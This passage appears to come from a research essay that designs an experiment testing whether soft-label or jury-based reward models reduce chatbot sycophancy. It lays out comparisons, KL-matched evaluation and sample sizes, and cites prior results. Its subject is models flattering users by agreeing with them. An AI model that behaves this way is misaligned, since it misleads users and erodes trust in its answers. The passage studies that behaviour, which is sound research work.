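A direct test would change only how the developers combine the judgements, keeping the replies, annotators and starting model the same. Each contested question would come in two versions, one from a supporter and one from an opponent. Each pair of replies would be similar in length and tone, but only one would agree with the user. About ten people who had not written the prompts would judge every pair and then state their own view of the issue. Some would judge the same pairs again later, to distinguish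 firm views from passing ones.

The researchers would then train several versions of the chatbot. The table shows which comparisons would be informative.

| Comparison | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| Soft labels against majority votes | Whether training on the split helps at all |
| Soft labels against majority votes softened by a constant | Whether it matters which pairs divided people, or only that reward gaps are smaller |
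| Averaged annotator heads against soft labels | Whether knowing who gave each judgement helps |
| A jury of people who often prefer correction against all heads averaged | Whether the choice of judges matters more than keeping their disagreement |
| A distributional model scored by a low percentile against the same model scored by its mean | Whether avoiding divisive replies reduces agreement |
| One reward per user against one shared reward | Whether personalisation increases agreement |

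Tests should include the easily overlooked comparison with a constant, because a constant accounted for most of the gain in Cho and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA 7B. Every version should also train on the same number of comparisons, which was not the case in Ali and colleagues' study of toxicity ratings.

Tests should also account for optimization strength. Soft labels produce smaller reward gaps, so at the same strength the policy moves less far from the starting model. It could look less sycophantic just because it has learned less. A fair test compares policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, and repeats the comparison at several distances. Picking the best of several replies would take less compute as a first test, but it depends only on how the replies are ranked. It would suit juries, which can reverse a ranking, but would miss any benefit from smaller reward gaps.

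The researchers would measure both the distribution of opinions each trained model states and how much those opinions shift depending on the user, since one can change without the other, as Vishwarupe and colleagues argue. The test should use full written replies and include users who are right, because otherwise a model that criticises everybody would look like a success.

The effect may be small. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same prompts with different grading instructions for the AI judge that supplied the reward. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Half the instructions emphasised one of these values, and half emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge was told to favour the values and 36.9% when it was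 told to favour their opposites. Values picked at random had mixed effects.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives another reason for modest expectations. It measured factual, opinion and social sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families, and found that training on preferences added little or no sycophancy. If sycophancy mostly has other sources, better preference labels will not prevent much of it. They might still remove some of what is already there, as the stakeholders' vetoes did.

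Detecting a small effect requires a large test. If majority votes led to a shift of 20 points and soft labels to a shift of 15, researchers would need about 3,000 replies to supporters and 3,000 to opponents from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that the replies are independent. Replies to the same question are not, so it is better to use many questions than to repeat a few. Training each version several times would show how much the shift varies by chance. If soft labels brought the model's neutral answers closer to the annotators' spread of views but left the shift as large as it was with majority votes, they would have changed the model's opinions without reducing its sycophancy.
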